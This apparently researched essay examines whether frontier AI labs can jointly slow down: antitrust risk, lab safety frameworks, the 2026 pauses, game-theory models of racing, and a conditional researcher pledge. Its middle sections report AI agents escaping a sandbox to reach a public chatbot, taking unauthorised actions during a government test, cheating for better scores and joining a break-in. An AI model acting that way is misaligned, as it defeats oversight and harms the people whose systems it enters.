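American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they supply, and a joint slowdown could look like such an agreement. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned in June that the law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had just proposed. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, had already argued that the risk of antitrust scrutiny alone could deter labs from testing models together or sharing information about dangers, even where this would clearly benefit the public. When asked in 2026 about cooperation between AI companies, the Justice Department's antitrust chief said his office monitored it, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*.

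Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that such competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to consider whether it would.

Amodei wrote in his September essay that he wanted the government to mediate safety talks between the labs or at least to issue "a narrow waiver" for some of them. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work.

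Six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They allege that the leaders' public statements on September 12 amounted to an agreement to slow down, and that this would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable. They say the coordination dates back to the July petition by lab staff. They seek to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

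The plaintiffs will have to show that the leaders made an agreement, and executives who endorse the same idea in public on the same day have not necessarily made one. But the suit may discourage lab leaders from discussing anything more specific, such as a date or a limit on computing power, because specific terms would look much more like an agreement. A waiver would remove that fear, but one seemed unlikely when the plaintiffs filed because President Trump had just rejected the calls to regulate, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

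The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own for safety. Antitrust law is therefore an obstacle to the conditional restraint that most of the leaders offer, but it gives none of them a reason to continue a dangerous training run at their own lab.

### What the written policies promise

In 2023, labs began making written promises to stop, in documents called safety frameworks. A framework lists capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company must have in place before it continues.

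Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first major policy of its kind, in September 2023. The company promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, whatever its rivals did. It loosened that promise in 2024 by reserving the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. On February 24, 2026, it dropped the commitment to pause. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The revised policy makes a narrower promise to delay development when Anthropic's leaders think both that the company is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Its firmest unconditional commitments concern disclosure,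 including regular reports on risk.

The highest level of dangerous capability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is "Critical". The first version, from December 2023, allowed OpenAI to continue developing a model only if safeguards kept its risk below that level. The April 2025 version requires OpenAI to have safeguards in place while it develops any model with a Critical capability, and to halt development until it has worked out what those safeguards should be. This version also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

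Google DeepMind never made as definite a commitment. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, said that if a model reached a danger threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or deployment or take other steps, such as more precise testing. Since 2025 the framework has also said that Google's adoption of these measures may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones.

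All three companies have given themselves more room to respond to rivals since they first made their promises, even as their leaders have become more alarmed. A sympathetic reader will say the companies learned that unilateral promises don't work in a race. A critic will note that the promise Anthropic withdrew would have been most useful in 2026. Six weeks after withdrawing it, Anthropic revealed the model whose hacking ability frightened the US government.

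The companies also decide for themselves when they have reached a threshold. After the Hugging Face attack, Nolan reported, several outside experts thought the models involved might already have reached OpenAI's Critical level, which would have required the company to stop developing them. OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied this at the time, but in August it placed a different model, Astra, at the Critical level for cybersecurity. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. But developers can rewrite their frameworks as long as they publish and explain the changes.

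### What the companies held back in 2026

| Company and date | What it held back | Building or release | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 7 | General access to Mythos Preview | Release | Nine weeks, until it launched a model of the same class |
| OpenAI, late July | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment | Building | Two weeks; longer for the largest planned run |
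| Anthropic, after incidents in late July | Training of unreleased models | Building | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, August 7 | Some internal work on Astra, and its wider release | Both | Under four weeks until release |
| OpenAI, late September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Building and internal use | At most 11 days |
| Anthropic, November 30 | Pre-training of its next model | Building | Until at least January |

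In April, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, but it had already finished building the model and its own researchers were using it. According to Axios, the model had learned on its own to find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their systems first. On June 9 the company launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, as it explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. The delay gave defenders about two months' head start and cost Anthropic some sales, though the company has not published an estimate of how much.

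Three days after that launch, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, which came back on July 1. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the fragile truce that followed. Nolan reports that officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The companies had no choice in either case, so neither episode is evidence about their willingness to hold back.

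OpenAI's first pause halted reinforcement learning for two weeks. It affected the building of models, but it was narrower than Altman's "We paused training" suggested. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer while OpenAI tried smaller ones, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. Seetharaman called the pause unusual for a company that had sharply accelerated its vetting and product development in the previous few years. OpenAI also permanently deactivated the unreleased prototype that had taken part in the attack. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at Encode AI, warned that this could give false assurance because, in his view, cheating for a better test score came more from training methods than from any particular model.

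Astra is the best test so far of a written promise to stop. OpenAI restricted internal work on the model in August, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported that it also delayed the wider release. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) notes that Astra was the first model at the Critical level, the highest danger level that OpenAI recognises. OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and restricted access to its most advanced hacking features, as Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (2026) had reported two days earlier. So the framework affected the company's behaviour, but it delayed the model by less than four weeks, and OpenAI itself judged when the safeguards were good enough.

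Research on stronger models continued. Five days after the release, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, according to Axios.

On September 20, despite the safeguards, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models, and this time it also stopped using them internally (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). It resumed training on October 1 after barring internet access from frontier training, a condition it had set itself. Three weeks later, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

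Anthropic also paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic disclosed the pause only at the beginning of September (Fortune, 2026). Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced any comparable pause in 2026.

These pauses were manageable for OpenAI. Leaving aside the largest run, its two interruptions to training lasted at most 25 days in total, or 7% of a year, and during August it redirected much of the computing power to other models. The new, permanent security measures may slow its work more. ThreatCluster's *OpenAI Halts Major AI Training Due to Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) puts the extra overhead at 20% for some workloads, which means the same computers do 1 / 1.2, or 83%, of the work they did before. Over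 a year, those workloads would lose the equivalent of nearly nine weeks, far more than they lost in either pause.

### Self-interest and the race

Critics suspect that lab leaders call for a slowdown because it would help their own companies. When Amodei published his September essay, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. A month earlier, David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, had mocked him for wanting a "DMV for AI", after the notoriously bureaucratic American vehicle-licensing offices. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. That is true, but regulation could still put newcomers at a disadvantage, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have lawyers and security teams, and a smaller rival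 would have to pay for them before it had much revenue. Anthropic also asked the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China, which would hold back Chinese competitors directly.

Critics have also long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or using warnings to advertise its products. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that the company first suggested a slowdown days after filing confidentially to go public. The timing proves little by itself, since large AI companies were raising money for most of 2026. The underlying claim about Mythos also had some substance. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, though it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

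Some of the companies' conduct is hard to explain as marketing. Anthropic kept quiet for weeks about a pause that it could have advertised. OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, ABC News reported. OpenAI's first pause is weaker evidence, because Hugging Face had already reported the break-in to the police and OpenAI could hardly have carried on as before. Anthropic did go public, on November 19, in what the Associated Press called the biggest such offering ever. Eleven days later, Amodei postponed the next model, although he had new shareholders to answer to and no incident had forced him to do it. An executive interested only in the share price would have had little reason to postpone it.

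The sympathetic explanation is that the leaders really are caught in a prisoner's dilemma. Zuckerberg's opposition supports this, because it shows at least one rich competitor would probably continue. So does Bessent's refusal to consider a pause, since a lab that stopped could not count on the government to stop the others.

But leaders sometimes overstate how little choice they have. Axios summarized their view as a belief that no single lab can realistically stop alone. OpenAI stopped twice in three months and, in between, released a model that it promoted as a "generational leap". The evidence from 2026 suggests that a frontier lab can withstand a stop of a few weeks. No lab has tried stopping for six months, so nobody knows how far that would set it back.

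The two explanations predict different responses to rules that would burden the leading labs themselves. A company that wanted only to burden its rivals would support the rules it already meets and resist the rest. OpenAI's efforts to weaken state proposals for mandatory audits fit that description, even though its chief scientist has called for mandatory safety standards enforced by auditors. Amodei has proposed an agency that would have the power to block releases from its first day, which counts in his favour because it could block Anthropic's. Both companies have promised to admit outside evaluators. A harder test will come when those evaluators find something embarrassing and the companies have to decide whether to let them publish it.

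OpenAI and Anthropic also paused mostly because their own agents had broken into other people's computers, or might, and such break-ins soon lead to investigations and lawsuits against the company. They have done much less about the runaway acceleration of AI research, whose harms would fall on everyone. OpenAI announced its automated research intern on September 6, between its two pauses. The nearest thing to restraint there is Amodei's promise that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research.

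## Models of races: when a few who continue undo the restraint of the rest

Mark Zuckerberg opposes the slowdown that most other heads of American frontier labs say they want, and one determined builder may be enough to produce a system that everyone else has decided against. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that this can happen even when nobody is greedy or competitive. The unilateralist's curse arises in groups where each member can take a step that affects everyone. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, believing they would do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and had not, but their restraint did not keep the rabbits out.

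Suppose that each of n actors goes ahead with probability p, independently of the others. All of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 5%, the chance that at least one actor proceeds is 23% with 5 actors and 64% with 20. If all 20 were persuaded to be much more careful, so that p fell to 1%, the chance would still be 18%.

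Bostrom and colleagues derive p from honest mistakes. A project has some true value to the world, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each actor estimates that value with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single actor wrongly approves the project 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor approves it is about 50% with four actors and 97% with 20.

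The actors' estimates in this model are right on average, but the most optimistic actor decides what the group does. That actor's estimate tends to be too high, just as the winner of an auction tends to overpay. AI researchers disagree widely about risk, so survey evidence that the typical researcher is cautious is a poor guide to what the boldest lab will do.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that actors in this position defer to the group, for example by majority vote. With five actors and the same errors, a majority would wrongly approve the project only 3% of the time, compared with a 58% chance that at least one would go ahead if each decided alone. But it isn't obvious who should vote. A vote among those able to build would leave out people who never acquired the means because they judged the technology unwise, which in AI includes everyone who stayed away from the labs on principle.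 A norm of deference might also restrain lone whistleblowers. It would probably have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers.

Actors who reason carefully can weaken the curse without a vote. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an online post, points out that an actor's decision matters only if nobody else acts, and in that case the others have probably noticed something that the actor missed. In the post's example, 15 actors each judge a project correctly 75% of the time. If each followed their own impression, there would be a 99% chance that somebody would carry out a harmful project. If they all allowed for what the others' inaction implies, an actor with a favourable impression would go ahead only about 15% of the time, and the chance of a harmful project would fall to about 43%. A majority vote would reduce it to about 2%. Frontier labs can't easily reason this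 way, because each can see several others building, which looks like approval even if the others are only trying to keep up.

### How a quorum changes the sum

Building frontier AI differs from releasing rabbits. Few organisations can afford it, which keeps n small, and each needs many skilled people to cooperate. These organisations also watch one another and respond to what the others do.

The need for cooperation can reduce the risk a great deal. Suppose 25 people each have a 16% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project. If any one of them could build it alone, the chance that somebody would is about 99%. If they instead work in five companies of five, and a company goes ahead only when at least three of its people approve, each company makes the mistake about 3% of the time, and the chance that at least one does so is about 15%.

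That figure assumes that colleagues make mistakes independently, but they see the same evidence, talk to one another and may have joined the company because they already agreed. If colleagues always agreed, each company would behave like one person, and the chance would rise to 58%.

Recruitment weakens the quorum further, because companies can select people who are willing to do the work. If only 5% of 4,000 qualified people were willing to work on a system, they would still be enough to staff a project that needs 200. The quorum protects the public only if there are fewer willing people than the project needs. Where staff build whatever the chief executive decides to build, the quorum is in effect one person. OpenAI's employees showed in November 2023 that they could overrule their board, but no lab's staff are known to have stopped a training run that way.

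### Trading safety for speed

The curse arises even among people who care only about the common good. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams that also want to be the first to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

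A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning, as opposed to losing to an equally careful rival, is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

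s = μ / (en),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. More rivals lower s because a team that will probably lose has less to fear from making its own AI unsafe. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 2, meaning that capability can vary twice as much as safety.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
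| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the danger rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind can't take many precautions without risking its lead. Extra teams usually raise the danger too, but they can lower it when capability matters much more than precautions and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1%.

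Only the winner's precautions count, so a majority of careful teams protects nobody unless one of them is far enough ahead to win while being careful. A crowded field may also do harm in another way. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) shows that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and can't react to one another, whereas real labs can slow down, see what their rivals do and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, restraint is an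 equilibrium and racing by both is not. In between, either pattern can persist, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

An invented example shows how high the risk may have to be before firms hold back. Suppose racing would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year, while pacing, or keeping level with safety, would raise them by only 10%. If the firms are level with each other and with safety, pacing is more profitable only if racing carries a disaster rate of at least 10% a year. The median researcher surveyed by AI Impacts put the risk at 5% over the whole future, which would not restrain firms that cared only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to society.

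Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues had concluded that teams are safest when they know nothing about one another. The conclusions differ because only Fudenberg and Koh let firms punish cheating by speeding up. Their model seems the better guide, since labs train new systems throughout the year and can respond to what they learn. It suggests that openness about unreleased systems would make pacing easier to sustain.

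Human players in an experiment reacted more to their opponent than to the danger. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up participants for a race of at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. The unsafe choice also paid more immediately, but it increased the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%.

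By contrast, an opponent's unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by about 1.8, and players who had fallen behind tended to take more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns only in exploratory analyses, after their planned hypotheses had failed. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment didn't test how people behave when a disaster would hit everyone. Still, it suggests that evidence of a rival slowing down may encourage restraint more than another warning about the danger would. In a similar warning about governments, reported by Axios, OpenAI research scientist Alex Zhao compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and said that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

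### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer to stop together. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in an essay on restraining AI development that the situation may be closer to a stag hunt. In that game, hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, so each wants to cooperate as long as the others do. A hunter who doubts that the others will cooperate does better to chase a hare alone.

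Carlsmith imagines two countries that could each build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50% if yours builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. To turn these risks into payoffs, suppose that surviving is worth 1 if your country leads the world afterwards, 0.4 if the rival does, and 0.7 if neither rushed. Suppose also that each is equally likely to finish first if both rush. Your payoffs are then:

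| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Each side does best by matching its rival, waiting if the rival waits and rushing if the rival rushes. If waiting reduced the risk of extinction only to 40%, however, the payoff when both wait would fall to 0.42, and each side would do better to rush whatever the other did. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma in this way once the risk that remains after waiting exceeds about 29%. So whether two rivals can trust each other to stop depends partly on the technical question of how much safer AI becomes when researchers have more time.

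Even in a stag hunt with these payoffs, waiting is the better choice only if a lab thinks its rival is at least 57% likely to wait too. This threshold is harder to meet when there are several rivals and any one of them can spoil the wait. If six other labs each have an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all six do is 53%, slightly below the threshold. All seven labs might therefore go ahead even if they all want to stop together.

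Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, describes a two-player game in which the best move depends on the chance of catastrophe. A player loses 1 unit by building AI, a lone builder takes 10 units from the other player, and each player loses 10 in a catastrophe. A player should always build if the chance of catastrophe is below 45% and never build if it is above 90%. In between, the best move is to do whatever the other player does. Grace stresses that the numbers are made up. If each player lost 100 units in a catastrophe instead of 10, the lower threshold would drop from 45% to about 8%. People who fear a rival's victory almost as much as extinction will therefore see a prisoner's dilemma in a situation that others see as a stag hunt.

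*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that the fear of being beaten keeps everyone racing. In its model, a catastrophe would harm every player alike, so it cancels out when a player compares the options. With Grace's payoffs, this reasoning works if the rival is certain to build and a second builder adds no risk, because your restraint then can't prevent a catastrophe and only the prize is left to consider. But if the rival would hold back too, the catastrophe no longer cancels out, because it can happen only if you build.

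*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race, which can create the rivalry used to justify racing. It also argues that the advantages of winning may be smaller than enthusiasts suppose. The size of the winner's advantage also matters in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a front-runner and a laggard. The winner of a safe race gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The smaller W is, the less a country loses by coming second, and the paper argues that self-interest could lead countries to agree to a moratorium.

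In all of these models, a player who thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to stop. Carlsmith points out that such a player would rush whatever the others did, and would not want even a slowdown that everyone joined. Zuckerberg's position looks closer to this than to that of a player who fears the danger and would stop if the others did. Reassuring this kind of holdout about rivals won't help, so the others would have to change the holdout's mind, offer something in return or get a government to step in.

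### A pledge that waits for others

In a stag hunt, a promise that takes effect only when enough others have made it removes the risk of stopping alone. In May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed a pledge of this kind, in which lab staff would agree to stop capability research. It would take effect once at least N employees of every frontier lab had signed, and would last at least K months. The proposal leaves N and K open, and suggests counting OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek as the frontier labs. Researchers would sign with their real names, which the organisers would keep secret until the pledge took effect. In the meantime, a website would show how many people had signed at each lab, without identifying the labs.

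Whether a walkout happens, and how large it is, depends on N, the number of signatures required at each lab. The proposal gives sample counts of 27, 98 and 125 for three labs. If N were 25, all 250 people would stop work. If N were 30, nobody would, because one lab would be three signatures short. Lowering N makes a walkout easier to trigger, but the walkout might then be too small to slow anything. Raising it makes it easier for one reluctant lab to block the walkout. If each of seven labs independently had an 80% chance of reaching N, the chance that all seven would reach it is only 21%.

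Bostrom and colleagues treat this kind of veto as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, since any member of the group can spoil a joint effort. In AI, the least worried lab decides both whether a system gets built, when any lab can build it, and whether a walkout happens, when every lab must join.

Publishing the count could also make the number of signatures jump suddenly. Suppose that at one lab 20 people would sign immediately, another 30 once they saw 20 signatures, and 50 more once they saw 50. The count would climb to 100. But if only 19 people signed at the start, it would stay at 19. A low count therefore wouldn't prove that few people were willing to sign, and organisers could gain many signatures by persuading a few more people to sign early.

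Verification is a serious practical problem. The website would have to confirm that someone worked at a lab without alerting the employer, and the proposal concedes that there is probably no risk-free way to authenticate a work email address. It would also be hard to check that signatories who stayed at work did only safety research. A dishonest lab could have loyal employees sign and then keep working while its rivals' staff walked out.

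People would give up little by signing until the count came close to N, so early totals might include some who would back out later. The proposal lets people withdraw and describes no penalty for breaking the promise, although publishing the names would make breaking it embarrassing. Managers would see the counts as well as signatories, which would give companies time to hire replacements or offer bonuses. Once many colleagues had left, the labs would have more reason to pay the remaining researchers to stay.

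Chinese researchers might lose their jobs and also face government scrutiny. One question in the proposal is whether Western researchers would take part without them. Leaving out any strong lab would limit how long a pause could usefully last. One commenter estimated that the labs they considered untrustworthy, including Meta and xAI, were two to five months behind the leaders, and concluded that a year-long pause would need xAI's staff to take part.

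Even a pledge that never took effect could provide evidence of researchers' willingness to stop. Many signatures would be stronger evidence than an ordinary petition, because signatories would be agreeing to a personal sacrifice if the pledge took effect. According to the proposal, if hardly anyone signed, that would show that researchers are reluctant to restrain themselves and so strengthen the case for government action. But people might also decline to sign because they distrusted the website or expected another lab to block the pledge, which weakens that inference.

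### "Someone else will build it"

Opponents of restraint often argue that someone else will build the system anyway, and some people who are very frightened of AI agree. Grace quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about extinction from AI, who predicted that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He expected five more actors to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first.

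Grace replies that commercial pressure is weaker than people think. She lists valuable technologies that societies have held back out of caution, such as human cloning, and notes that others are neglected even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. The comparison with AI has limits, because so many people now have money at stake in AI. Axios reported in July 2026 that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI.

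She also thinks coordination needn't involve a treaty that everyone is tempted to break. People have a selfish reason not to build a system that would probably kill them, so good information might be enough to stop most of them. She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant lab leaders of the danger would produce "a decent slow-down", though she admitted to having little evidence. Events in 2026 partly tested this. The heads of four leading labs endorsed a slower pace on a single day in September, but the pauses their companies had announced by early December lasted only weeks. Either the leaders were less convinced than they sounded, or being convinced isn't enough while each still expects the others to continue.

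Grace also objects to treating a rival's behaviour as fixed. If the United States would slow down if not for China, then China is in an excellent position to propose a joint slowdown, and someone could point this out to Chinese officials. Carlsmith similarly warns that assuming the other side will defect can be self-fulfilling. In a stag hunt, a government that announces that its rival will never stop gives the rival a reason to continue.

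Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of unilateral restraint. A lab that is ahead can "burn" its lead by spending the time on safety, which it can do without falling behind until the lead runs out. Or a lab can drop out and accept that it will fall behind. The objection that someone else will build the system is strongest against dropping out, because the remaining labs can continue. A lab might still drop out to ease the pressure on its rivals, to do safety research that everyone can use, or because it refuses to risk destroying humanity even if someone else will.

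Collective restraint weakens the "someone else will build it" reply because it can bind the other developers too. Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international agreements, though still fairly pessimistic about both. A government can require every company in its country to prove that a system is safe before building it. For agreements between countries, he puts most of his hope in controlling computing power, because the most advanced chips depend on a few suppliers, such as the Dutch equipment maker ASML and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and large data centres are hard to hide.

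Better algorithms are much harder to police, and they steadily reduce the computing power needed for a given result. Carlsmith calculates that, at recent rates of improvement, a holdout with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years. He concludes that countries could restrain one another for at least a few years, but that a pause of several decades might be impossible to enforce. An agreement would also need a way to approve new systems once they were safe. That might require a country to show its most sensitive methods to inspectors who could pass them to a rival.

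Carlsmith doesn't think restraint is always justified. A delay leaves people exposed for longer to other dangers, from ordinary disease to engineered pandemics, that safe superintelligence might reduce. He estimates that each extra year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, which he thinks is easy to achieve at first. He worries more about enforcement. An authority strong enough to stop every holdout in the world could abuse that power, and a badly designed agreement could let an authoritarian government take the lead.

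## How much progress would slow if many researchers stopped

Even if someone is certain to build a system eventually, restraint by others can delay it. The length of the delay depends on whether every lab loses some of its researchers or whole labs stop work.

A simple model covers the first case. Suppose that the speed of research depends on labour, L, and computing power, C:

speed = L^a × C^(1−a).

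Both inputs start at 1, and the parameter *a* measures how much labour matters. METR (2026) used this standard economic formula to study the productivity of AI researchers. It notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group headed by Daniel Kokotajlo, makes a similar assumption about labour and computing power.

If 30% of researchers leave and a is 0.5, speed falls to 0.7^0.5, or 0.84 of what it was, a drop of 16%. An advance that would have taken 12 months then takes 14.3, about ten weeks longer. Speed falls by a smaller percentage than staff numbers because each remaining researcher has more computing power for experiments.

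Nobody knows the value of a. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a company divides its budget efficiently, a equals labour's share of research spending. The paper cites a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If a is one third, the same departures reduce speed by 11%, and the advance takes 13.5 months.

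However, salaries may understate what researchers contribute. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, point out that AI companies can't simply pay more to get faster or much better staff. They imagine a company with the usual amount of computing power but a fifth of the staff, a fiftieth of the working time and nobody of above-median ability. Greenblatt guesses that it would make at most a tenth of the usual progress. If cutting labour 250-fold has that effect, a is at least about 0.4, or somewhat less after allowing for the missing talent. This estimate rests only on intuition, but it falls between the other two values.

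Computing power also keeps growing while researchers are away, which shortens the delay. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan models a lab that halves the computing power it gives to capability research. An 18-month advance would then take 25.5 months if the lab's resources stayed fixed, but it takes 22.1 months in the model because the lab has more chips by the later stages. The same assumed growth would reduce the 14.3 months above to 13.6.

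### Can computing power replace people?

The formula assumes that a lab can partly make up for missing staff with more experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input replaces another. A value of 0 means that neither can replace the other, 1 gives the formula above, and higher values mean easier replacement.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this number from the wages, staff numbers and computing costs of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they treated computing power as the input, they got 2.58, which means computing power can easily replace people. When they instead used the number of experiments near the size of the largest models that a lab could afford, they got a value indistinguishable from zero. They had only 27 observations and assumed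 that every lab's research computing was always a third of its training computing. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. For comparison, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing.

Most of this disagreement does not matter for a moderate walkout. The table shows how much progress would slow if labour and computing power started out equally important.

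| Elasticity of substitution | 30% of researchers leave | 90% leave |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (first estimate) | 16% | 54% |
| 1 (the simple formula) | 16% | 68% |
| 0.7 (American manufacturing) | 17% | 76% |
| 0 (second estimate) | 30% | 90% |

The loss reaches 30% only with complete inflexibility, and the 12-month advance then takes 17.1 months. Even this assumes that the lab had no more researchers than its computing power could keep busy. A lab with surplus researchers would not slow down until the surplus had gone.

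Managers could also move computing power from customers to research. If a is 0.5, research would need 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as much computing power to offset the loss of 30% of staff. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic spent about 60% of its computing budget on research and development in 2025. Anthropic would have had to raise that share to about 86%, leaving little for the customers who bring in its revenue.

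### Replacements and stars

A lab that loses people will try to hire others. If it replaces two thirds of the 30% who left with equally good researchers, its labour falls by only 10% and its speed by 5%, so the advance takes 12.6 months. If it replaces everyone but takes six months to do it, and works 16% more slowly during that time, it loses about one month.

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, losing 30% of its staff would return a company to its size four to six months earlier. If the company was already recruiting as fast as it could, new hires would not fully make up for the loss, because it would have hired them anyway and would still have had the people who left.

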